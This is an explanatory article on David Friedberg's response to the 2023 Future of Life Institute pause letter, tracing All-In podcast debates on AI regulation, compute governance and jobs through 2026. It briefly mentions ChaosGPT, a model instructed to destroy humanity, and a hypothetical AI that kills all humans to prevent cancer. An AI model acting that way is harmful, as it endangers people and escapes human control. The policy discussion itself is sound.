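# David Friedberg's reaction to the 2023 Future of Life Institute pause letter

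## The pause letter and the podcast that discussed it

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), or the pause letter, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, the language model OpenAI had released that March, for at least six months. The institute is a nonprofit founded in 2014 to work on large-scale risks from new technology. The letter drew tens of thousands of signatures and started an argument in the technology industry over whether anyone could or should slow AI down. David Friedberg, an entrepreneur and investor who studied astrophysics and became known for his work in farming software, joined the argument on *All-In*, a weekly podcast he hosts with three other technology investors. The four discussed the letter in episode 122 (the March episode), on 31 March 2023, and kept arguing about AI regulation through the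 spring.

### What the letter asked for

To train a model, a developer runs a huge body of text through a program and adjusts billions of numbers inside it until it predicts the text well. For the strongest models, this takes very large numbers of specialised chips and lasts weeks or months. The finished numbers, called the model weights, fit in a file, and anyone who has the file can copy and run the model. A halt to training therefore takes effect before there is anything to copy, at a stage that few companies can afford to reach. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published on the same day as the March episode, describes the institute's targets as "a very small pool of actors".

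Under the proposed pause, all other AI work could continue. Companies could keep selling the models they had already released, and researchers could keep studying and improving them. The institute wanted more research on making existing systems more accurate, easier to interpret and more trustworthy. Headlines soon shortened the demand to a pause on "A.I. development", which is much broader than what people had signed.

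The institute called for a public and verifiable pause that included all the key developers. If the labs could not arrange one quickly, the institute wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Much of the later disagreement was about this request for government action.

In calling for a pause, the Future of Life Institute argued that AI labs were in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that even their makers could not understand, predict or reliably control. It asked whether people should let machines flood information channels with propaganda, automate away all jobs (including the fulfilling ones), build nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber and replace humans, or risk losing control of civilisation. The institute held that "unelected tech leaders" should not make these decisions, and that developers should build powerful systems only once there was good reason to think the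 effects would be positive and the risks manageable. OpenAI had recently written that independent review before training future systems might become important "at some point", and the institute replied that this point had come.

The more distant of these worries involve artificial general intelligence, or AGI, a system that matches human ability across most mental tasks. Several labs had made AGI their stated goal. The Future of Life Institute said it was assuming that AGI was possible and would come sooner than many expected, but conceded it might be wrong. The worries about propaganda and jobs do not depend on that assumption.

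The institute called on labs and independent experts to use the pause to write shared safety protocols, with outside auditors to check compliance. The protocols were meant to ensure that any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The institute also wanted developers to help policymakers set up a regulatory system. Its proposals included new authorities dedicated to AI, tracking of the largest pools of computing power, watermarks to separate real from synthetic content, audits and certification, legal liability for harm, and public money for safety research.

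None of this could be done in six months. The Future of Life Institute acknowledged that the governance measures would "undoubtedly" take longer, and said the pause was meant to help build the political will for them. The letter's wording, "at least 6 months", leaves it unclear when the pause would end. It could be read as a call to stop training until the protocols meet the safety standard, however long that takes, or as a call for a six-month pause with no guarantee of any result.

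The letter also did not define a model's "power" or explain how anyone would verify a halt, as Kahn (2023) pointed out in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*. The institute responded to the first point by proposing to use the total computation in a training run as a stand-in for power and to apply the pause above some threshold, but it gave no figure for the threshold.

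The institute cited several precedents, including limits on human cloning and on altering the human germline, and above all the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists who had halted certain recombinant DNA experiments agreed on rules for resuming them. Asilomar shows that researchers can pause their work and resume it without destroying their field. It is a weaker precedent for a pause among rivals, because the biologists were mostly academics who were not racing one another to market, as the institute believed the AI labs were.

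### Dates and signatures

The institute's page dates the letter 22 March 2023, but the public launch came a week later. According to Platformer's *The AI industry really should slow down a little*, the institute released the letter on a Wednesday, which would be 29 March, and Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023) gives the same date for Bengio's signature. An embargo probably explains the gap, because the institute has said that someone shared the letter on social media before the institute was ready to publish it. Pranksters then added false names to the list. The staff tightened their checks and vouched for the names displayed at the top.

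The letter had more than 1,100 signatures by the time of Kahn's first-day report, and 31,810 in August 2026. The best-known early signatories were Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The most eminent scientist among them was Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Bengio and Stuart Russell, the co-author of a standard AI textbook, had also advised the institute's staff on the drafting; most other signatories first saw the text when asked to sign. Two heads of AI companies also signed, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented when Kahn's story ran, and a spokesperson for Anthropic said only that it was helpful for people to be debating different approaches to safety.

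### The first objections

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, gave his answer on the day of the March episode, in an interview with another podcast, *Hard Fork*. Asked why he could not simply email his engineers and tell them to stop, he said this would mean little if other companies carried on. *Google CEO won’t commit to pausing A.I. development* (Mollman, 2023) quotes his conclusion that "there is no way to do this effectively without getting governments involved". Pichai called it a collective action problem. A lab that stops alone loses ground to the others, so nobody stops, even if all would be content to halt together.

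The institute's staff described the same trap. They suspected that the labs wanted to pause but felt unable to, and they hoped a joint public commitment would relieve the pressure. They had also named government as the fallback. Pichai favoured regulation, thought the letter's spirit was good, and wanted more time to think it through. He was therefore closer to the signatories than the headlines made it seem, although he would not be the first to pause.

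Other critics objected most to government involvement. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist known for early work on deep learning, agreed with Pichai that only governments could enforce a moratorium, and opposed one for that reason. Kahn quotes him calling the proposal "a terrible idea" and describing government-ordered pauses of poorly understood technologies as "anti-competitive".

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies much of modern AI, left Google in 2023 to warn about the technology. He still thought the call for a pause made little sense, because "the research will happen in China if it doesn't happen here", a remark to the American broadcaster NPR that appears in Mollman (2023), *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause*. The Future of Life Institute's answer to this objection was that six months was too short for anyone to catch up, and that nobody would "win"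 by building a system they could not control. The first point holds only if the pause actually ends after six months. The second depends on how likely such a system is, and Hinton and the institute held fairly close views on that.

Other critics disliked the letter's premise. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, thought it fed the hype about AI and drew attention away from harms existing models were causing. Narayanan suspected it would help the companies it was supposed to restrain. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, by contrast, argued that six months was far too short and that the halt should be indefinite.

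According to Mollman's report, Musk said at a technology conference in France in June 2023 that he had signed the letter to put his opinion on the record. "I didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause," he said. His position was odd because he had co-founded OpenAI and been its largest early donor before breaking with it in 2018, and had incorporated his own AI company on 9 March 2023, shortly before the letter appeared.

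The signatories wanted a public, verifiable halt by all the leading labs, but none followed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April 2023 that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time, but this applied only to OpenAI. The company released GPT-5 in August 2025.

### Friedberg and his co-hosts

Friedberg came to the subject as someone who used computing and built companies, and he has never run an AI lab. He was born in South Africa in 1980, grew up partly in Los Angeles and earned a degree in astrophysics at Berkeley. According to Climate One's speaker biography, *Dave Friedberg*, he worked as a mathematical programmer at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, then in investment banking and private equity, and then in corporate development and product management at Google.

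In 2006 he co-founded WeatherBill, which sold insurance against bad weather. The company later moved into agriculture, changed its name to The Climate Corporation, and used weather, soil and field data to help farmers make decisions. Monsanto, the seed and chemicals company, bought it in 2013 for $1 billion according to AgFunderNews, a farming technology trade publication, or $1.1 billion according to other accounts.

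His next venture was The Production Board, which invests in food, agriculture and the life sciences and also starts its own companies. Friedberg says on a page of the investment platform Opto that it began around 2017, but AgFunderNews traces its investments back to 2015. Early holdings included a Canadian quinoa grower and a company that makes egg proteins from yeast. He set it up as a holding company to avoid the deadline of an ordinary fund, which has to sell its investments after some years and return the money.

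The Production Board started Ohalo, a plant-breeding company, in 2019. Ohalo edits genes so that a crop plant inherits the whole genome of both parents instead of a random half from each. In AgFunderNews' *Armed with $100m in funding, Dave Friedberg unveils ‘boosted breeding’ tech*, Friedberg explains that statistical models help breeders choose which two plants to cross from what may be millions of possible pairs. He became Ohalo's full-time chief executive only in November 2023, so his main job at the time of the March episode was still at The Production Board.

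The All-In Podcast advertises "insider takes on business, technology, and society", and its hosts have founded, run or invested in technology companies. Jason Calacanis is an angel investor who earlier sold a network of blogs to AOL. Chamath Palihapitiya, a former Facebook executive, founded and runs the investment firm Social Capital. David Sacks was chief operating officer of PayPal, founded the workplace-messaging company Yammer and co-founded the venture capital firm Craft Ventures. Sacks later became the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. In March 2026, as ExecutiveGov reported, he became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, with Friedberg among its first members.

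All four make money by owning parts of technology companies, and a rule that slowed AI could cost them some of it. Friedberg has a fairly specific interest because he set up The Production Board in partnership with Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Google was one of the few firms that would have had to halt training. Listeners are entitled to know this, but it has no bearing on whether his arguments are correct. Musk had a commercial interest in favor of a pause, since he had a new AI company to build.

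## What the hosts said about the letter on 31 March 2023

Two automatic summaries and the show's notes describe the March episode, but none of them gives Friedberg's opinion of the pause letter. It is therefore unconfirmed whether he discussed the letter at all that day, or whether he called a six-month pause workable or warranted. These sources only paraphrase his remarks on jobs and on a bill aimed at TikTok.

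Summify's summary of All-In Podcast's *E122* (2023) covers the letter but rarely names a speaker. A second automatic summary of the same episode names speakers but omits the letter. Both summaries are adequate for the outline of the conversation but unreliable on exact wording. For example, Sacks had just published a blog post on the "give-to-get" model, which Summify calls "gift to get".

### How the letter came up

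The hosts spent almost 24 minutes discussing whether Google or OpenAI would win in generative AI. Friedberg said that regulatory scrutiny and bureaucracy held Google back, and Palihapitiya thought its middle managers could hinder innovation. The hosts then discussed the letter, which described this race as dangerous.

That part of the show lasted about 26 minutes and covered both AGI and jobs. The hosts probably discussed the letter first, because the links in the show notes for All-In Podcast's *E122* seem to follow the order of the conversation, and the letter comes before a post about an artist's job. It is unclear who raised it. Summify calls the letter a "petition" and lists researchers from DeepMind, Google's AI lab, among the signatories, along with Musk and Wozniak. The DeepMind researchers signed as individuals, but they were asking their own employer to stop training.

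The hosts also discussed self-improving AI. A model that is good enough at programming and research could help design its successor. If the successor is better at the same work, the next generation may arrive sooner, leaving the people in charge less time to check each system before a stronger one replaces it. Summify links this to the fear of losing control of the future to superintelligent machines. It attributes the discussion only to "experts", though the show notes list no guest.

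Such a process would speed up if each improvement made the next one easier to find, and slow down if the remaining problems got harder faster than the models got better. A halt to training would interrupt it in either case, since each new generation needs a new training run. A halt would do less about another concern in Summify's account, that AI systems might act without human oversight. OpenAI had just introduced plugins that connected ChatGPT to services such as the grocery company Instacart and the restaurant-booking site OpenTable. The plugins let an already trained model do new things in the world, and the proposed pause would not have covered them.

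### The dispute over jobs

One of the hosts, though it is unclear which, drew a comparison with Kai's Power Tools, a set of plug-ins that automated some of a designer's work in the image editor Adobe Photoshop. The comparison is only partly apt, because designers using the plug-ins still had to compose the picture themselves. Midjourney, a program that generates images from written descriptions, can do much of that too.

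Summify mentions a 3D artist who lost a role to Midjourney. The post in the show notes, from a forum for the 3D program Blender, is titled "I lost everything that made me love my job". That sounds more like a complaint about what the job had become than about unemployment. It also fits the concern about fulfilling jobs in the pause letter. Evidence that new technology does not reduce the total number of jobs would not address this artist's complaint.

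Palihapitiya thought AI differed from earlier technology because it could replace human judgment. According to the second summary, he said this was unprecedented in "closed-loop systems" and gave medical diagnosis as an example. In engineering, a closed loop is a process that measures its results and uses them to correct itself. Diagnosis only partly fits this definition, because doctors often find out late or never find out whether they were right.

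"Unprecedented" also seems too strong. Banks had used credit scores for decades for decisions that once depended on a loan officer's judgment, and Friedberg's own Climate Corporation had done something similar for farmers. But each of those systems did a narrow job, while a single language model can draft a contract, write code and suggest a diagnosis. If Palihapitiya meant that breadth, he had a good point. It is also close to the letter's opening, reposted in *FLI open letter* (Stein-Perlman, 2023), which warns about systems with "human-competitive intelligence", a lower bar than superintelligence.

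Sacks expected higher productivity and new opportunities, not just job losses. That week he had used ChatGPT to help research and write a blog post about how AI startups could obtain training data that their competitors lacked, and he found that it made the writing much faster.

His view rests on a familiar economic argument that when workers produce more per hour, prices can fall, and customers may buy more or spend the savings on something else, either of which creates work. Whether a particular trade gains or loses jobs depends on how much more of its product people buy at the lower price. Sacks's example doesn't settle this, because he works for himself and keeps the time he saves. An employer whose staff writers became twice as fast could ask for twice as many articles or lay off half the writers.

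Coding is a harder case for Friedberg. Summify names Accenture, Cognizant and TCS, three large IT services companies, as possibly among the first to replace white-collar workers with AI. Much of their business is selling programmers' labour. If a project needs half the hours, clients would have to order about twice as many projects to keep everyone busy. They might, since a lot of software is never written because it costs too much, but a general rule about productivity can't guarantee it.

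Friedberg seems to have taken a position between Sacks's and Palihapitiya's. He compared AI to previous technological transitions but acknowledged that it had unique capabilities. It is unclear from either summary which transitions he meant or how important he thought those capabilities were. If he considered them a minor qualification, he was close to Sacks, but if he thought they might break the historical pattern, he was conceding most of Palihapitiya's argument.

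### What the parallels can answer

Past transitions are useful evidence about employment, since there have been many of them and economists can compare the work people did before and after. The evidence is less comforting for individuals than for the economy, because the people who lose the old jobs are often not the ones who get the new ones.

Earlier tools like the spreadsheet are much weaker evidence about loss of control. A spreadsheet could put a bookkeeper out of work, but it could not design a better spreadsheet, and nobody worried about being able to switch it off. Someone could accept everything Sacks said about productivity and still want a pause because they feared losing control of AI. But Friedberg made his comparison in a discussion of white-collar jobs and may not have offered it as an answer to the letter, so it would be unfair to treat it as a failed rebuttal.

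A broader version of the parallel is that people have often feared new technology and been wrong. This is a reason to be sceptical of alarm in general. But it is evidence about how people react to inventions, and it doesn't help much in judging whether a system that improves itself would stay under human control, which requires an argument about the system.

### Friedberg on the RESTRICT Act

The episode's last segment was about the RESTRICT Act, a Senate bill that Mark Warner proposed in response to worries about TikTok and other technology from foreign adversaries. Friedberg was seriously concerned that it threatened the open internet. Sacks called it the "biggest bait and switch" from Washington because he thought it restricted American citizens instead of just TikTok. The hosts agreed that the bill was badly written and went too far, and suggested simply removing TikTok from app stores.

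The hosts worried about the bill's vague wording. Summify describes fears that the executive branch could monitor network traffic and punish Americans for using banned software, or for reaching it through a VPN, which routes a user's traffic through another computer. The show notes link to an article in the magazine *Reason* on whether the bill could make using a VPN a crime. Warner's office said the bill was aimed at companies, not individual users. The hosts would presumably reply that courts go by a law's text rather than its sponsor's intentions, a reasonable point about a bill with criminal penalties. The bill never became law, but in 2024 Congress passed a narrower one that worked partly through app stores, much as the hosts had suggested.

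This is the clearest account of Friedberg's attitude to government control of technology in the March episode, but he was discussing the RESTRICT Act, which was quite different from the proposed pause. The Act worried him because of what it might do to the open internet, which nearly everyone uses. The pause applied to only a handful of companies, and a government could check on them without watching anyone's internet traffic. His objection would apply more directly to a ban on downloading or sharing model weights, since enforcing that could mean monitoring what ordinary people copy and run.

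## Friedberg's case against slowing AI, April and May 2023

In April, two weeks after the March episode, the hosts spent about 35 minutes of All-In's *E124* discussing how to regulate AI. An automatic transcript records Friedberg's arguments. It doesn't name the speakers, but the hosts address one another often enough to identify most of them.

None of them mentioned the pause letter in that debate, and the official show notes, All-In (2023), don't link to it. Friedberg was arguing against AI regulation in general. He came closest to addressing the institute's proposal when he warned that "any attempt at regulation, or slowing down" was "fraught with peril", since people could get on a plane and do the work elsewhere. A pause is a way of slowing down, so he would presumably have opposed it, but some of his arguments apply to it much better than others.

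### A drug regulator for AI

The debate grew out of AutoGPT, a free program that lets a language model prompt itself. The user gives it an assignment, and it writes a task list, works through it and adds tasks as it learns more. A friend of Sacks had used it to plan a child-friendly wine tasting. Someone had also released ChaosGPT, a version instructed to destroy humanity, mostly as a stunt.

Palihapitiya wanted each model to pass a government review before its developer could offer it to the public. He proposed a new agency modelled on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell a drug in the United States. The new agency's experts would run each model in a sandbox, a closed-off copy of the internet, and watch what it tried to do. Companies that rent out computing power would have to refuse any model that failed. Palihapitiya had once run Facebook's developer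 platform, which tested outside programs in a similar way, and he thought a review might take weeks.

He also thought regulation was coming whatever the hosts wanted. Without a new agency, he expected officials to stretch old laws until the Supreme Court had to sort out the result, as with Section 230, the 1996 law that shields websites from liability for their users' posts. Later events gave some support to his prediction that officials would improvise. When the White House intervened over the release of Mythos, an Anthropic model with national-security uses, it had no specific legal authority to block the release. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* quotes Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, who called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

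Palihapitiya accepted that approval would cause friction for small developers. He said the worst "AGI type outcomes" were bad enough to be "worth slowing some folks down", which put him closer to the letter's signatories than any other host. But he wanted to inspect models after they were trained, rather than stop labs from training them as the institute wanted.

### Too early to know what to regulate

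Friedberg's first objection was that the technology was changing too quickly for anyone to write sensible rules. He said new applications appeared every week and "we don't even know what we have here yet". Sacks said the more quotable line from the episode, "We don't even know what to regulate", as *E124* (2023), an unsigned summary, correctly records.

Sacks took the argument further. He argued that AI had no agreed test comparable to the double-blind trial used by drug regulators, in which neither patients nor doctors know who is getting the real drug. A reviewer of AutoGPT would see a program that plans wine tastings and have to guess what else someone might ask it to do. Palihapitiya found this "laughable" and bet that experts from DeepMind and OpenAI could agree on a test.

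Sacks had the stronger argument on general approval. A drug company applies for approval to treat a particular condition, but a language model has no particular use, and sandbox testing shows only how it responds to the instructions the testers think of. Testing for one dangerous ability is easier, because a reviewer could check whether a model can break into a Windows computer without first listing everything else it might do.

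Friedberg's uncertainty is much less persuasive as an objection to the pause, because the institute started from almost the same premise, that nobody understood these systems well. It concluded that the labs should hold off, whereas Friedberg concluded that regulators should. Who was right depends partly on whether mistakes made in the meantime can be undone.

It also depends on how people learn what AI can do. Friedberg was impressed by AutoGPT and by a Stanford and Google experiment in which simulated characters organised a birthday party. Both were new uses of already-trained models, and the pause would have allowed that work to continue.

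Ball later made a fuller version of the "too early" case in an interview with Robert Wiblin. He worried that premature rules would lock in the wrong tools and institutions. That is a serious objection to a permanent agency of the kind Palihapitiya wanted, but a weaker one to a halt that really is temporary.

### Copying a model and training one

Friedberg said, "I think regulating what software people can write is a near impossible task." He conceded that the government could restrict what people sell. He compared AI to biology, where a company needs approval to market a drug but nobody can easily control what researchers do in a lab.

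This is close to Palihapitiya's position, since he too would have let people build whatever they liked until they released it. They disagreed about how much restricting release would achieve. Friedberg pointed out that people with bad intentions would not submit a model for review or run it on Amazon's servers. They would set up their own servers, perhaps in another country, and connect them to the internet. Palihapitiya had no good answer to this.

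The biology comparison supports Friedberg's case less than he supposed. American laboratories must register with the government before holding certain dangerous pathogens, such as anthrax. Inspectors can enforce that rule because it covers a physical thing in a known place, so they don't need to know what every biologist is thinking or writing.

Friedberg's most concrete argument was that GPT-4 by some estimates took up only a few terabytes, so a person could keep it on a hard drive or an iPhone and run it on servers anywhere. He exaggerated about the iPhone, since the largest one then held one terabyte. Running the model is also harder than storing it. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of the time, had 80 gigabytes of memory, so a two-terabyte model would fill 25 of them. Still, a small company or a well-funded criminal group could rent 25 chips, so if the weights of such a model leaked,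 Friedberg's description would be roughly right.

GPT-4's weights were not public. OpenAI kept them on servers it controlled, and AutoGPT sent its requests there, so OpenAI could cut off a user it caught doing harm. Sacks relied on this when he said the big AI companies already had safety teams watching for misuse.

The larger problem with the argument, as a reply to the letter, is that training costs vastly more than copying. Altman said that spring that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. Very few companies could pay that, and they needed thousands of chips, most of them designed by Nvidia and made by TSMC in Taiwan. People who want to govern AI through computing power start from these facts. Chips are countable physical objects, they sit in large buildings that use a lot of electricity, and they can't be copied like a file. A government could halt the largest training runs by dealing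 with a few companies and their suppliers, without controlling what anyone else writes.

Checking compliance would still be hard. A data centre looks much the same whether it is training a new model or serving an old one, and a lab could split a training run between sites or stop just short of a legal threshold. These difficulties are reasons to doubt that anyone could have set up a reliable check in a few weeks, and they are better objections than the size of the finished model file.

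The ease of copying models can even support the institute's side. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes the worry that open models, whose weights anyone can download, may put dangerous tools beyond any company's power to restrict or recall. If Friedberg was right that nobody can control a model once it spreads, precautions have to come before then, and the surest one is to delay training it.

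### Other countries

Friedberg thought the economic gains from AI would be enormous and that a country that held back would lose them. If the United States slowed down, he said, the work would continue elsewhere and Americans would end up following. He didn't expect a global agreement either, because the world's more than 180 countries had struggled to coordinate on finance and climate change. Sacks agreed that other countries "will beat us to the punch".

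Palihapitiya replied that the United States didn't need a global body. Europe, Canada and Japan each have their own drug regulator, and he expected AI regulators to develop in the same way, with overlapping standards. This would protect Americans from a bad product sold in America but do little about a dangerous model trained and run abroad, which was Friedberg's point.

But the proposed pause would have needed only a few countries, not 180, because few had companies that could train a model stronger than GPT-4 in 2023, and all of those companies depended on the same small group of chip suppliers. The US government had already restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, without a global agreement. According to *E124* (2025), a page that scores the hosts' predictions, large Chinese companies later got around the controls by training models with Nvidia chips in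 Southeast Asian data centres. This is close to Friedberg's warning about getting on a plane. But training abroad took money and effort, so the controls still restrained these companies somewhat, though less than the US government wanted.

Climate change is an especially hard case for cooperation because almost everyone burns fossil fuels. Friedberg left out a more hopeful precedent, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. A few companies made most of those chemicals, and nearly every country eventually joined the agreement. But those companies could sell substitutes, while an AI lab that stopped training would have had nothing to sell in place of the next model.

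The institute answered the concern about China by saying that six months was too short for anyone to catch up. Palihapitiya said AI was improving so fast that its next six months would equal 10 to 12 years of progress in other technologies, which, taken literally, would undermine that answer. He was counting new products, which did seem to arrive every day or two, but most of them ran on the same few models. The prediction-scoring page cites research finding that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a rival would need about 40 per cent less computation after six months, which is a real gain but far less than a decade of progress.

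The letter's wording allowed for a pause that ended on schedule or one that ran longer, and foreign competition is a strong objection only to the longer one. A halt by all the key developers, including Chinese labs, would have removed most of Friedberg's worry, though he would surely have said they'd never agree to it.

### The open internet

Friedberg pressed Palihapitiya on how he would stop people from running unapproved models on their own servers. Palihapitiya suggested blocking traffic from internet addresses in countries whose oversight the United States did not trust. Friedberg replied that such a policy had to lead to measures like this, because anyone who could move data across the network could cause trouble from anywhere. He said real enforcement would mean "monitoring and firewalls and safety protocols across the open internet".

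Calacanis defended the proposal by comparing AI to cars. Someone may build a car without brakes or airbags and drive it on his own land in Napa, but it must meet federal safety standards before he takes it on a public road. The open internet is the public road in this comparison. But a car has to be physically present to hit anyone, and police can stop it. A program on a server in another country can reach an American bank without passing through a checkpoint. The government would have to build one, and Friedberg objected to that.

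Friedberg was right on this point about the policy he was discussing, and Palihapitiya practically conceded it with his blocking scheme. But the objection, like Friedberg's complaint about the RESTRICT Act, doesn't apply to a halt on training.

### Outcome-based law

Friedberg wanted the government to forbid harmful results and leave the tools alone. Breaking into a computer and stealing personal data are already illegal, whichever program the thief uses. He pointed out that a criminal could forge letters in Microsoft Word or create fraudulent accounts in Excel, and nobody proposes licensing either program. A version of this idea reached Congress in 2025, when senators considered a provision that would have barred states from regulating AI but exempted "generally applicable" laws. The Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1, according to LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable”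 Laws*.

Outcome-based law has the advantages that courts understand fraud and hacking and that a student can try a new idea without first consulting a lawyer. It is probably the right place to start for ordinary crimes.

Palihapitiya replied that AI changes who can commit the crime. A hacker used to need technical skill, but a person with a capable agent might only need to describe a flaw in Windows and ask the agent to use it to bring down a plane. Calacanis described a program that produced endless fake bank websites and improved its emails based on which ones fooled people. He thought the result could be chaos if such tools let criminals commit ten times as much fraud. Neither host showed that AutoGPT could do these things in April 2023, and Sacks reasonably complained that they were "postulating capabilities that don't yet exist".

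Even so, Word is a poor comparison for the tools they were describing, because it doesn't pick the victim or carry out the fraud. A law against the outcome also works mainly by threatening punishment, so it does little against an attacker who expects to die, can't be traced or is protected by a foreign government. Sometimes nobody intends the harm. One host mentioned the old science-fiction example of an AI that kills all humans because it was told to prevent cancer, which would leave no one to prosecute and no one to enforce the law.

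That example is far-fetched, but it is the kind of danger the signatories had in mind when they wrote about losing control of civilisation. Society already restricts some tools in advance, such as explosives, because punishment comes too late for the people nearby. The real disagreement was over whether advanced AI is more like explosives or Excel, and Friedberg mostly assumed it was like Excel.

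Sacks added that the police would have AI too. He compared the alarm to early fears about Bitcoin, which critics dismissed as money for drug dealers and blackmailers. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, then helped investigators catch many such criminals. The hosts enjoyed the story of James Zhong, who exploited a bug in the Silk Road drug market to withdraw more bitcoin than he put in. Years later, federal agents found the keys to the bitcoin in a popcorn tin in his bathroom.

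The story is good, but the parallel is weak. Bitcoin keeps a permanent public record of every transaction, so investigators could follow the money long afterwards. A model running on someone's own machine leaves no such record. The delay also matters, because agents can seize stolen bitcoin years later but can do nothing comparable after a plane crash.

### Insiders and the people with something to lose

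Friedberg suspected that fear was driving the demand for regulation. He called this fear "quite contagious" among people with "significant assets or significant things to lose", who saw AI creating new competitors and wanted the government to prevent it. He contrasted them with the many people who stood to gain. He thought anyone might soon be able to describe a video game in plain English and have software build it immediately, without a publisher or programmer.

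Some established companies surely do want protection, but the description doesn't fit the letter's academic signatories or Palihapitiya, the one host calling for a regulator. Earlier in the same episode, he had talked cheerfully about betting against big software companies and funding hundreds of one-person teams to replace them. And if having money at stake discredits a person's view of AI, it also discredits the view of an investor who expects to profit from AI.

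Sacks made a stronger argument about self-interest because it concerned how an approval system would work, regardless of its supporters' feelings. He said software had flourished through "permissionless innovation", in which a college dropout could start a project without asking anyone, and that an approval agency would favour companies with lobbyists and political donors. He added that he was not ruling out regulation forever.

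Calacanis was more alarmed than Sacks by what the tools could already do, but he wanted the industry to regulate itself, as Hollywood does with film ratings. Sacks was sympathetic to the idea, and the two argued over who had suggested it first. Neither noted that the institute's first request, a voluntary halt, was also a form of self-regulation, and that the labs had not complied.

### Altman at the Senate

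The hosts returned to the subject in episode 129, on 19 May 2023, after Altman testified to the Senate. He had proposed a new agency to license the training of models. His proposal was closer to the letter than Palihapitiya's plan was, because it would involve the government before a model existed.

Only a fragment of Friedberg's response survives as a direct quotation. *E129* (2025), from the same prediction-scoring site, quotes him as saying that there was no "great or easy path" to this kind of oversight, and "certainly won't be in 5 or 10 years", once models had moved "on to the edge of the network", meaning users' own phones and computers. The attribution is believable, because in April he had said that all technology starts in the centre and moves outward. An unsigned summary, *E129* (2023), also reports that he stressed that models were getting smaller and more widespread. Summify's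 *E129* compares overseeing open models to auditing upgrades of Linux, the free operating system that thousands of people modify, but doesn't name the host who made the comparison.

Friedberg had some recent evidence. The show notes for All-In's *E129* (2023) link to MPT-7B, an open model that MosaicML had just released. Willison (2023) noted that MosaicML trained it from scratch in nine and a half days for $200,000, about one five-hundredth of what Altman said GPT-4 had cost. MPT-7B was far weaker than GPT-4, and the pause would not have applied to it. But the cost of training a model at any fixed level keeps falling, so a limit that affected a handful of companies in 2023 would affect many more people a decade later unless it was raised. Friedberg's argument therefore applies to training under a permanent licensing system, but hardly at all to a six-month pause in 2023.

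Sacks accused Altman of going straight for "regulatory capture", in which an industry's leaders shape the rules to keep out competitors. Bill Gurley, another technology investor, made the same charge that September, saying that the leading companies were spreading a negative message about open-source AI because it was their biggest threat (Fortune, 2023). But in May 2025 Altman returned to the Senate to warn against rules that would slow American companies down (Fortune, 2025). *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, by thezvi, quotes a summary in which he calls mandatory vetting before release "disastrous". He may have wanted a licence only while it suited OpenAI, or he may have changed his mind. Either way, capture is a poor explanation for the pause letter, because a pause would have stopped OpenAI from building on its lead.

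The hosts also discussed how AI relates to nuclear technology, and the show notes link to an article about the investor Warren Buffett comparing AI to the atom bomb. Neither the notes nor the summaries identify who raised the comparison on air, and Friedberg's view of it is unknown.

The nuclear comparison is more useful for training than for finished models. Governments limit the spread of nuclear weapons largely by controlling enriched uranium and plutonium, which are scarce and hard to make, even though much of the basic physics is public. Advanced chips play a similar role in training. But a finished model, unlike a bomb, can be copied and sent to others.

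## Friedberg's later views and what happened to his predictions, 2024 to 2026

Friedberg still opposed government control of AI in 2026. In 2023 he had mainly argued that nobody could enforce such controls, but three years later he talked at least as much about the psychology of the people who wanted them.

### The conversation with Altman, May 2024

Altman came on the podcast in May 2024, and the hosts asked him about several proposed AI laws, including one in California. One host, probably Friedberg, complained that lawmakers wanted officials to review and approve a company's code and model weights before it could release anything. The transcript of All-In's *In conversation with Sam Altman* doesn't name the speakers, and Calacanis had just offered Palihapitiya the next question, so the complaint may have been Palihapitiya's. But Palihapitiya had proposed a similar approval system a year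 earlier, and the arguments are very close to Friedberg's in the April episode.

Friedberg said people wanted to control AI because they had a hard time understanding it and were scared, and that "in 12 months, none of this stuff's going to make sense anyway". Altman agreed that any detailed law would soon be wrong, but that was why he wanted an agency, which could change its tests as the models changed. Friedberg's argument is a good one against writing technical requirements into a statute, but it is much weaker against a regulator who can revise them.

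The California bill was almost certainly SB 1047, and the host exaggerated it. The bill would have made developers of the most expensive models write safety plans, test for catastrophic abilities and certify their own results. Officials would not have read the weights or approved each release. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

Altman wanted an international agency to run safety tests on models that might be able to improve themselves or design and deploy a bioweapon, and he compared this to certifying an aeroplane. To avoid burdening startups, he would have accepted a rule covering only models trained on computers that cost more than $10 billion, or even $100 billion.

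The host didn't object to this. He asked how to "get that to happen", and said he feared "almost like a dark ages type of era" if governments restricted the technology. If the host was Friedberg, he came closer to accepting a safety test before release than he had in 2023. But he was questioning a guest, and may only have meant that testing a model's behaviour was less bad than auditing its code.

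### The 2026 case for optimism

Friedberg commented on AI policy from outside government until March 2026, when he joined the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which has no power to make rules. That September, Basu (2026) described President Trump's AI doctrine as "accelerationist" and the alliance between his movement and Silicon Valley as remarkably durable in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*. Friedberg's seat on the council doesn't show how much he contributed to either. Sacks, who had already worked in the White House, was better placed to influence them.

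In April 2026 Friedberg told Chris Williamson, host of Modern Wisdom, that humans are programmed to worry about the future because they once had to watch for predators. As examples of such worries, he listed the great flood of biblical times, plague, starvation, climate change and COVID, then added, "now it's AI".

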